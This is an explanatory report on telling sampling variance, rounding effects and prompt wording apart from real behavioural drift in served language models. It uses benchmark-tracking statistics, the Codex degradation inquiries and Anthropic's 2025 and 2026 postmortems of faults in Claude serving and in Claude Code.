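An operator reading a service's logs will find customers with the same problem getting different answers, for any of three reasons. The service may be sampling at a temperature above 0, as its designers intended. Rounding may have changed which of two almost equally probable tokens the model selected. Or the customers may have worded the question differently, which is the most likely reason in ordinary traffic, since few people type the same sentence.

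Rewording a prompt changes the input, so the differences it causes are not output variance. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* measured the effect of rewording on nine models, mostly small or old, with up to 15 paraphrases of each prompt. The average distance in meaning between answers ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. These distances also include ordinary sampling variance, because the models ran at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3. Removing it would require running each wording repeatedly.

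An operator can separate the effects of sampling, rounding and wording using one message from the log. Replaying it word for word 20 times at the usual settings shows the combined effect of sampling and rounding. Repeating the test at temperature 0, if the provider allows that, shows the effect of rounding alone. The operator then writes a few rewordings and runs each of them 20 times. If "My lamp arrived 24 days ago, can I return it?" mostly gets an offer of cash and "Can I send back a lamp I've had for 24 days?" mostly gets store credit, the service is sensitive to wording. A deterministic server would not fix this, and would make it harder to notice because repeating any one wording would always give the same answer. The better fix is to state in the system prompt when to offer cash.

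### Sixteen runs per model in a study of financial tasks

Banks particularly want repeatable answers because auditors may ask how a decision was made. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three American banks, writing database queries in SQL, and summarising information for clients in a set format. "Drift" in their title means what this report calls variance. They ran every combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows how many of the 16 outputs were identical at temperature 0.

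| Model | Annual reports | SQL queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Granite-3-8B | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 9 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The study reports these results as percentages and uses them to rate the two small models as suitable for all regulated work and GPT-OSS-120B as non-compliant. It attributes the difference to the models' architecture.

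Sixteen runs are enough to show that GPT-OSS-120B varied far more than the two small models in this set-up, because a difference as large as 2 out of 16 versus 16 out of 16 would almost never occur by chance. But 16 runs are too few to establish that the small models never vary. The study's 95% interval for a perfect score extends down to 80.6%, and a model that gives a deviant answer once in ten runs would still pass a 16-run test about 19% of the time. In the Feynman experiment, 16 runs would have missed the "New York City" version 88% of the time. To rule out a deviation rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 runs that all give identical output.

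The architectural explanation is even weaker. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a 235-billion-parameter model by changing the kernels, and vLLM lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models verified for its batch-invariant mode. Variation that disappears when the kernels change comes from the serving software. Also, Qwen2.5-7B ran on a local machine, while the other four models ran on IBM's cloud, where other customers' traffic may have affected them unequally. Granite-3-8B still produced identical outputs on that cloud, so sharing a platform doesn't always cause visible variation.

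Any difference in the text, even a comma, also counts as a failure. But two SQL queries can be worded differently and return the same total.

### When variance needs a response

The wording of a response often changes without changing the answer. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three loads. On standard SGLang, varying the load changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's text on 790 of the problems but its final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points for either model, though noise in benchmark scores can be large enough to mislead, as a later section shows.

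The operator can accept the variance if people read the answers and the facts in them agree, as with the two versions of Feynman's birthplace. If another program reads the answers, it should ignore harmless differences, for instance by stripping the formatting marks that broke the GPT-4 programming test or by comparing numbers instead of strings.

The operator can also restrict the model to output that fits a given template. This works even on models that no longer accept a temperature. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* directs customers who need valid JSON, a common data format, to structured outputs or strict tool use. A template guarantees that the refund field contains "cash" or "credit" but doesn't determine which. If that choice varies when it should not, the operator can put the rule in the system prompt or make the choice in ordinary code instead. Voting over several runs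 is another option, and a later section covers its limits.

Fixed settings and deterministic kernels are most useful to developers who need to reproduce a fault or check that a change to their own code had no side effects. They are a poor basis for an audit that may come years later. Xin and colleagues point out that their outputs match only within one deployment, with the same model and the same fixed choices. A commercial model may be gone by the time of the audit. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its name. A bank that stored the prompt, settings, model version and full output at the time can show the auditor what the system produced without rerunning the model. Khatchadourian and Franco kept such logs for all their runs.

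They also caution that they measured repeatability, not correctness. In the mathematics test, SGLang's deterministic mode produced exactly the same text under all three loads, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B that text included 84 answers marked wrong. Some of the 84 reflect mistakes in the answer key, but on a corrected set of 1,209 problems the model still got at least 39 wrong in every configuration Xin and colleagues tried. Because the right and wrong answers in deterministic mode were equally repeatable, repeatability could not show which were wrong.

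## A daily coding benchmark: telling a real decline from noise

In September 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that faults in its systems had made some of Claude's answers worse (see the next section). MarginLab, a company independent of the model developers, responded by testing Claude every day. Its tracker runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 50 programming tasks and publishes the share that the agent solves. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that asks an agent to change the code of an existing project so that a set of tests passes. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

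In late January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 50% for one day and 54% across 655 runs over the past month, against a baseline of 58%. MarginLab labelled the monthly fall statistically significant, but not the daily one. The page set off a long discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where several commenters were sure that Anthropic was secretly serving a cheaper version of the model.

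If the served system had changed, the 4-point fall was behavioural drift. If it had not, the fall was output variance.

### How certain was the 58%?

Each run either passes or fails. If every run passes with probability p, independently of the others, the average of n runs has a variance of p(1−p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, and about 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. A fall therefore counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is larger than

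$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.58, this comes to 13.7 percentage points for 50 runs and 3.8 for 655. The daily fall of 8 points is well within the first limit and the monthly fall of 4 points is just outside the second, which matches both MarginLab labels.

But the formula treats 58% as the exact truth. One commenter on frontpage objected that MarginLab seemed to count the uncertainty in only one of the two numbers, although the baseline was also a measurement. The variances of two independent measurements add up, so if the baseline came from n₀ runs the limit is

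$$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}$$

If n₀ was also about 655, the limit rises to 5.3 points and the monthly fall no longer exceeds it. Chance would produce a gap of 4 points or more in about one in 26 comparisons with an exact baseline, but in about one in seven with a baseline of 655 runs.

It is unclear how MarginLab arrived at its 58% baseline. Commenters asked why it chose that figure and why the graph began on 8 January, and one wondered whether that day had been unusually good. MarginLab did not answer them in the thread. Taking the rounded percentages at face value, the baseline would have needed about 5,500 runs for a 4-point fall to be statistically significant. At 50 tasks a day, that would have taken 110 days, but the model under test, Claude Opus 4.5, was only about two months old. If a lucky start had made the baseline 2 points too high, every later period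 would also look 2 points worse.

The tracker has since moved on to newer models. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives its later thresholds as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. Starting from 13.8, the simple formula gives 5.2 for 350 runs and 2.6 for 1,400, both above the published thresholds. Allowing for an uncertain baseline would raise these results further, so the later version does not seem to allow for it either.

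### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

The formula has a second weakness: it overstates the day-to-day noise in MarginLab's results. It assumes that each run draws new tasks from a large pool, but MarginLab reruns the same tasks. An agent can fail a task because the task is too hard for it or because that particular run went badly. If the served system stays the same, only the second cause varies from day to day.

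Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by writing the score on question i as s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's average score on that question and ε_i is the luck of one run. For results that are either pass or fail, the variance of a single result then splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]$$

The first part is the variance between tasks, and the second is the average variance between runs of one task. If 29 of the 50 tasks always pass and 21 always fail, all the variance is between tasks, and the score is exactly 58% every day. If each task instead has a 58% chance of passing, all the variance is between runs, and the daily score will vary by up to 14 points from 58% even when nothing has changed. One run per task isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, as with the March GPT-4's score on composite numbers.

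Because the same tasks are rerun, Miller recommends a paired test. For each task, the tester subtracts the earlier pass rate from the later one, then averages the 50 differences and calculates the standard error from their spread. Each task is equally hard in both periods, so variation in difficulty between tasks doesn't affect the comparison.

How much this helps depends on the tasks. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two thirds of the variance is between runs. That would lower the 5.3-point limit to about 4.4, and the January fall would still be below it. The fall would exceed the limit if less than about 56% of the variance was between runs. MarginLab may therefore have been right about the January fall, but showing this would have required the results for each task.

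Even a paired comparison can't reliably tell a real decline from noise on a single day. A fall from 58% to 50% means the model solved 25 tasks instead of 29. The clearest evidence of a decline would be four tasks going from pass to fail and none going the other way. But if a task that changes is equally likely to change in either direction, four changes will all go the same way in one comparison out of eight.

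Runs from the same day may also score high or low together because they share that day's server load. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests, where many questions concern one passage. On one such test, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. A simple precaution is to treat each day's average as one observation and measure how much those averages vary.

Reruns reveal little about how well Claude Code would do on other tasks. If difficulty is spread as in Miller's example, running each of 50 tasks thirteen times still leaves the pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro as a whole uncertain by about 9 points either way. This is acceptable for a tracker, which is meant to detect changes in the score rather than estimate performance on other tasks.

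### Checking every day

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about one time in twenty. Running it daily for 30 days on a service that never changes gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. About half of those alarms would be apparent improvements, but the chance of at least one false decline is still 53%. MarginLab also tests weekly and monthly averages, which raise the risk of a false alarm further, though by less than separate tests would because they overlap with the daily results.

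The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For 30 daily tests of 50 runs, that raises the limit from 13.7 points to about 22, a fall most users would notice without a tracker. It makes more sense to choose a few longer windows in advance and ignore single days. MarginLab's developer accepted much of this and said in another discussion that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and that the weekly averages were more sensitive.

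### What a larger sample costs

In the best-known objection in the thread on frontpage, Ofir Press, a co-creator of the original SWE-bench, argued that random events, including overloaded servers at Anthropic, could cause much of the movement in a score from 50 tasks run once a day. Press would use 300 tasks and run them 5 or 10 times a day.

The tracker's developer also wanted more runs, but estimated that one day's 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. MarginLab was instead using a $200-a-month subscription with usage limits. The table extends that estimate of API costs to larger samples, using the two formulas above.

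| Runs | Limit if the baseline is exact | Limit if the baseline has as many runs | Cost at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.7 points | 19.3 points | $100–150 |
| 350 (one week) | 5.2 | 7.3 | $700–1,050 |
| 655 | 3.8 | 5.3 | $1,300–2,000 |
| 1,500 (Press, 5 times a day) | 2.5 | 3.5 | $3,000–4,500 |
| 3,000 (Press, 10 times a day) | 1.8 | 2.5 | $6,000–9,000 |

Press's design could detect a drop of 3 or 4 points within a day, but it would cost a volunteer project more than $1 million a year. MarginLab can collect 1,500 runs at a thirtieth of the daily cost by spreading them over a month, but a fault that lasts three days would then mostly be averaged out.

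A fall must also be larger than the limit for a tracker to find it reliably. If the true fall equals the limit, the measured fall will be below it half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, Miller's formula multiplies the standard error by about 2.8 instead of 1.96. The fall must then be about 20 points to be detected with one day of 50 runs, or 7.6 points with two samples of 655 runs. Pairing lowers both figures, as does repeating each question. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

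### The explanation from Anthropic

Thariq, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied in the thread that a problem was introduced on 26 January in the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools, and that the team rolled it back on 28 January. He did not answer when asked what the problem was and how much it had mattered, but later added that the team had written new tests to catch it.

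This may explain a bad day, but it can hardly explain the whole month's decline. Three days of testing account for at most 150 of the 655 runs. To pull the overall average down by 4 points on their own, those runs would have had to score roughly 40%, about 17 points below the rest. The one low day the commenters discussed was at 50%. The rest of the decline was either chance, a baseline that was too high, or some other change nobody has identified.

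The harness is part of the served system, so any decline it caused was behavioural drift. The fix was to undo a software release, and users got the fix by updating Claude Code.

### When the instrument changes

The tracker could not have told a harness fault from a change in the model. According to the description quoted in FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab always uses the latest Claude Code release and the newest model. That is the right choice for measuring what customers experience, but the harness may change several times in a month. A second set of runs on an old, fixed release would help narrow down the cause. If both sets get worse, the problem is probably on Anthropic's servers, and if only the set on the latest release does, it is probably in the harness.

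Server errors can also lower the score. If requests for 4 of the 50 tasks time out and the tracker counts them as failures, the expected score drops from 58% to about 53%. That is more than the whole January decline, even though the agent never got to attempt those tasks. Press regarded overload as noise, but another commenter replied that a tracker ought to measure this kind of decline because customers suffer from it too. Counting passes, failures and unfinished runs separately would address both views. Leaving out unfinished runs can also mislead, because long and difficult tasks are more likely to time out. MarginLab's total of 655 runs is not a multiple of 50, so at least one day's set was incomplete or irregular.

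SWE-Bench Pro scores an answer by running tests, so the same code gets the same result as long as the test environment stays fixed. Many other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which can change. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* scored eight saved outputs from Google's Gemini with ChatGPT as the judge, under three successive versions of the judging set-up. The average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but the whole difference came from the judge because each version scored the same outputs. The paper advises fixing the judge's version and never pooling scores from different versions. If the judge has to change, rescoring the old outputs with the new one makes the scores comparable again.

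Replacing the benchmark means starting a new baseline, so a tracker of one model should keep the same tasks as long as the model still fails some of them. An index that ranks new models, however, needs harder tasks from time to time. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recently replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its indices with a newer set, DeepSWE.

### A tracker that keeps its parts fixed

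A later project, LiveNerf, avoided most of these problems. It began testing Claude Opus 5.5 on 24 September 2026, about two and a half days after the model's release. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports that the project first ran 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge four times each. The model got about 97% of them right every time or wrong every time, and a small change in the model would rarely show on those. The project kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right, and has run them every day since with the same release of Claude Code, the same prompts and the same grading.

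It also fixed its comparisons in advance, using ten-day windows and a stricter 99% threshold. The first window, the baseline, scored 58.4%. The next two scored 59.2% and 57.1%, and neither difference from the baseline came near the threshold. The standard error of each difference was 1.8 points. It would have been about 2.5 if the roughly 780 answers in each window had been treated as unrelated, so repeating the same questions did reduce the noise.

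NinjaHawk also tested the tracker by making deliberate changes. Reducing the model's reasoning effort from high to low cut accuracy by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, and output length by 62%. At medium effort, the loss of accuracy was within the noise, but the output was still 26% shorter. If a provider lowered the effort without announcing it, the change would therefore probably be detectable in token counts before accuracy. MarginLab's tracker now also records tokens, running time and tool calls.

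A second check shows how little a flat line can prove. NinjaHawk substituted an older model, Claude Opus 5, and measured a fall of 3.8 points with a standard error of 6.3, which is no evidence of a difference at all. The daily windows contain more runs than that check did, but their smallest detectable change is still about 6.6 points. LiveNerf's result rules out a large, lasting decline on these questions and leaves smaller ones open. (Tests on token probabilities, which a later section describes, can find much smaller changes.)

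Choosing questions that the model sometimes misses probably also favoured badly written ones, since those get mixed results too. An audit of 80 of the chosen questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. NinjaHawk left these questions in because removing them partway through would have changed the benchmark.

### Complaints as evidence

Users try far more kinds of work than any benchmark covers, so they may notice a fault that 50 tasks miss. But their reports are hard to combine. In the January thread, some people wrote that Opus 4.5 had regressed by a whole generation, while others wrote that Claude Code kept improving. One commenter with a fixed set of test prompts found no change in coding but consistently worse answers to questions about fabrics and motorcycles. Another, who runs a consumer product built on language models, had several times announced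 an improvement that had not gone live, and users immediately wrote in to praise it.

The number of complaints also grows with the number of users, and people who come to trust a tool give it harder work. OpenAI faced all of this in autumn 2025, when complaints about Codex, its coding agent, increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. A thread on its forum, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, mixes claims that the answers have become worse with reports that the program hangs and questions about whether the service is down, neither of which concerns the quality of the answers.

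OpenAI put a team on the question full time for a week. It gave users a feedback command that let engineers trace a conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, moved all its own staff onto the set-up that customers had, and sorted more than 100 reports a day. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the team that it had found no single large cause, but several small ones:

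- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI took it out of service. With an unchanged mix of machines this is output variance, which would explain bad answers here and there better than a steady decline.
- More sessions were using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and carries on from the summary. Accuracy fell with each compaction. Here the users' inputs had changed, so a user could see worse results from an unchanged service.
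- A fault in the sampling code sometimes made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in one example from English to Korean. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The team also reran its tests on every release of the Codex program from version 0.40 on, and on two months of prompt changes, and found no decline. The inquiry is better evidence than the complaints because the team connected individual reports to particular machines and code. But the company was investigating its own product, and the team missed something.

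Two months later, an outside developer, Fitch, found the fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces it to a security change that first shipped in version 0.43 on 1 October 2025, inside the range that OpenAI had tested. The change altered the settings that Codex passed to the other programs it started, which could make those programs fall back to a slower way of working without an error message. The fault appeared only in the released version and only on computers set up in certain ways, so OpenAI's tests would have missed it if its own machines were set up differently. Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026, with measurements and steps to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. Users who said that Codex had become slow could have been right, even though the model was answering as well as before.

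The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 have had no comparable follow-up. Within days of the model's release, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), reported that users found it much less capable than at first, and that some Chinese-language users believed OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The outlet blamed a shortage of computing power but gave no measurements and quoted no statement from OpenAI. Some users said that an app update on 15 September had helped a little, but people also said this about the improvements that never went live. 快科技 linked to a web page that tries to identify the model from the random numbers it picks. This tests the claim about weaker models directly, but the article does not say how often the page is right.

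## Two periods of degraded Claude responses, in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, and again in March 2026, more and more users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Both times Anthropic investigated and found real faults. In September 2025 it published *A postmortem of three recent issues* about the first period, and on 23 April 2026 it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* about the second. Each report traces the complaints to three causes.

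| Cause | Part of the served system | Active | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Routing | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some platforms | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted token probabilities | Server configuration | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 |
| Most probable token dropped | Sampling code and compiler | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
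| Lower reasoning effort | Default setting in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | Context handling in Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 25-word limit between tool calls | System prompt of Claude Code | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

All six were behavioural drift, because the same request tended to get a worse answer after a certain date than before it. None of them involved a change to the weights, so pinning a model version did not protect users. In both periods, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback, and took weeks to find the causes.

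### Requests on the wrong servers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic was preparing some servers for conversations of up to a million tokens. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests of ordinary length to these servers, which produced worse responses for reasons Anthropic does not explain. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

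If f_t is the share of requests that reach the wrong servers at time t, customers get answers from a mixture of two distributions:

$$P_t(y\mid x)=(1-f_t)\,P_{\text{right}}(y\mid x)+f_t\,P_{\text{wrong}}(y\mid x)$$

The mixture can drift even when both distributions on the right stay the same. This happened on 5 August, when f_t rose from zero, and again from 29 August.

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were, so this example assumes that a task succeeds 60% of the time on the right servers and 40% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average success rate falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 percentage points. With 16% affected, it falls by 3.2 points. By the formulas used for the daily coding tracker, detecting the smaller fall with 80% probability would take about 1.5 million runs before the change and as many after it. Detecting the larger fall would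 still take about 3,700 runs before and 3,700 after, and those after the change would all have to fit into the worst hour. An engineer who knows which server gave each answer needs only about 94 answers from each group, because the difference between the groups is the full 20 points.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. If 1,000 users sent 20 requests each and the router chose afresh every time, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would give about 150 users at least one answer from a wrong server, and hardly anyone more than two. If every user instead stayed where their first request landed, 8 users would get all 20 answers from wrong servers and the other 992 would get none. The average falls by 0.16 points in both cases, but in the second, eight users have good reason to say that Claude has become worse, and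 almost anyone they ask will disagree.

The real traffic was somewhere in between. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and some of those users had many messages misrouted.

Sticky routing can also mislead testers. Twenty consecutive runs in one conversation may all reach the same server, and the results will then look consistent whether that server is good or bad. New conversations at different times of day give a better sample of the servers in use.

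The share of requests that were misrouted also depended on where the customer bought access. Anthropic sells Claude through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults of 2025 did not affect these outside platforms. A customer could therefore have run a large enough set of test questions on two platforms on the same day, and a gap between the scores would have suggested that the fault was in Anthropic's servers rather than in the model.

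### Tokens that should have been improbable, and one that disappeared

On 25 August 2025 Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPUs, the Google-designed processors that run part of its service. A change meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked questions in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. The syntax errors are much easier to mistake for ordinary variance than the Thai greeting, because models sometimes make them anyway.

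The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token. Before drawing a token at random, Anthropic's software discards the improbable ones using top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. In the refund example, "cash" has a probability of 0.73 and "credit" 0.27, so both stay. If the software drops "cash" by mistake, only "credit" is left, and the customer gets store credit even at temperature 0.

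Anthropic had found a similar bug in December 2024, when its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. The code computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Two operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the token that really was most probable was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it on 26 August 2025 when they deployed what they believed was a proper fix.

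But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in the compiler. A large model occupies dozens of chips, so finding the most probable tokens means sorting across all of them, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. The method's normal errors affect only the least probable tokens, which hardly matter. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiler fault made the method return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token. This could happen even when that token was far more probable than any other, whereas the rounding differences between batches described earlier can only change the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

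Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A tester who looked at only one day would have seen output variance and had no reason to call it anything else. Over a longer period it was drift, because the failures began on one date and ended on another.

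Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which by then was no longer much slower. This fix also changed the answers a little. Anthropic warned that the software might now treat tokens near the top-p threshold differently, and that a few customers might need to adjust their top-p setting.

### Claude Code with less reasoning and fewer words

The three changes of 2026 were in Claude Code and two related products and did not affect the API. In the first, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message inside the program explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the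 setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the old default and called the change the wrong trade-off.

Anthropic's tests had detected this loss, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. Easy tasks would have shown no loss, as Saxton (2026) found with one mid-tier model in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*. Saxton used two small tests, one with faults planted in code and one with mathematics problems, and ran each test three times at each of low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks, and the only difference was that high effort took longer. Saxton adds that these results don't show how the model would do on long, hard work, where an agent needs the extra reasoning.

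The third change came on 16 April, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had tested the wording for several weeks and seen no decline. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

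Anthropic does not say whether the 3% means percentage points or a share of the earlier score, how many evaluations it ran, or how noisy they were. Without pairing results task by task, a tester would need about 4,200 runs with the line and 4,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall from a 60% pass rate. One bad result among many evaluations can also be due to chance. Chance is less likely here because two models showed the same fall, and removing a line from a prompt has almost no downside, so Anthropic was right not to wait for more certainty.

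### An agent without its reasons

The second change of 2026 caused drift that lowered average quality and also produced reasoning failures. When Claude Code works on a task, the reasoning behind each edit normally stays in the conversation history, where the model can refer to it on later turns. Servers also cache the text they have already processed so they don't have to process it again with every request. The server clears this cache after a period of inactivity. If the user then returns, the server has to process the whole history again, which is slow and uses up much of the user's usage allowance. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens of history, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

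On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a programming error, it deleted reasoning on every later turn as well, so each request kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost the reasoning for the current step. It kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions.

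Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to tidy up an old billing program. The agent finds a function that nothing in the project seems to use. It works out that a separate invoicing program calls the function at the end of each month, so it leaves the function alone. The programmer then takes a 70-minute lunch break. When work resumes, the agent can still see the files and its own edits, but not its earlier reasoning about the invoicing program. A few requests later it finds the function again, concludes that nothing uses it and deletes it. The project's tests all pass, but the invoicing program fails at the end of the month.

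The deletion is a reasoning failure because it is plausible but lacks a necessary step. Yet the model reasons as well as it did in the morning. The software discarded a premise the model needed, so the remedy is to repair the software. A reviewer who read only the steps would probably blame the model. If the agent kept the function when the session was replayed with its full history, that would show that the missing history caused the deletion.

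Users could also have mistaken this fault for the decline that sets in during long conversations, since it appeared only after a long pause and starting a new session removed it. To recognise it as calendar drift, a tester would have had to replay the same session, including an hour's pause, on a release from before 26 March and on a later one. Short, uninterrupted tasks would not have revealed the fault.

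Each deletion also changed the history, so the server could not reuse its cache and had to process more text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Someone tracking usage per session might therefore have noticed the fault before it showed in any score of answer quality.

### Contradictory complaints

All three of the 2025 faults were active at once from 26 August to 2 September, with different symptoms on different models. In 2026 the first two faults overlapped for twelve days, and the third began six days after the second ended. A Claude Code user who never left a session idle could have noticed a decline in early March, a recovery on 7 April and another decline on 16 April. One who took long breaks would have found late March the worst. Anthropic says the result in both years looked like inconsistent degradation, with no sign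 of a single cause.

In such a period, the average of all complaints or scores is close to useless. Sorting the complaints by model, platform, release and kind of session makes them informative, because each fault is then frequent in one group and absent from others.

### What the tests missed and what found the causes

In 2025 Anthropic checked new versions with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the run still passes a benchmark that scores only the end result. Another is that, for privacy, its engineers have limited access to users' conversations, particularly those nobody has reported, so they could not look at many of the bad answers. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect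 them with that day's change in load balancing, which looked routine.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that Mike Hearn, a software engineer commenting on Hacker News, was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small part of a program against a known correct result. This is a good objection for the compiler fault. Anthropic had a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, and an automatic test could compare the two without a benchmark, though it would have to try the particular batch sizes at which the fault appeared. A unit test of the model code would not have found the routing error, because the code on each server may have worked as intended. Counting the short requests that arrive at servers reserved for long ones would check for that error.

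Engineers first saw the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. Users then described problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and Anthropic withdrew the code from that model on 12 September. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. Detailed reports from users helped to isolate the faults, according to the incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

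In 2026, human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests, and the staff's own use of the product all missed the fault that deleted reasoning, partly because many employees were not using the customers' version. An internal experiment with message queues made the fault harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its own automated reviewer, which found the error when using Opus 4.7 with access to all the related code, but not when using Opus 4.6.

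### Testing a change before everyone gets it

After the first period Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, better tools for tracing users' reports, and continuous quality tests on the systems that serve customers. The continuous tests address the routing error, which a test on a separate machine would miss because it never passes through the faulty router. They may also have helped in 2026, when the company could confirm immediately that the API and the servers behind it were unaffected. But the new faults were in Claude Code, which tests of the API do not cover.

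The April 2026 remedies focus on the product. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and every change to its system prompt has to pass a broad set of evaluations for each model. Anthropic will also continue with *ablation*, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring what changes. A 40-line prompt needs 41 rounds of testing, one with the full prompt and one without each line. This method can miss the effect of lines that overlap. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either one may change little, and only removing both would show the effect. Testing every pair in a 40-line prompt would take another 780 rounds. This matters in practice because Anthropic found that the 25-word limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

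Anthropic announced soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. In a gradual rollout, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the soak period is how long the company watches it before giving it to more users. If the company assigns users at random, it can compare the old and new versions on the same days. Server load, the mix of tasks and the mood on social media then affect both groups alike, whereas they may differ between March and April.

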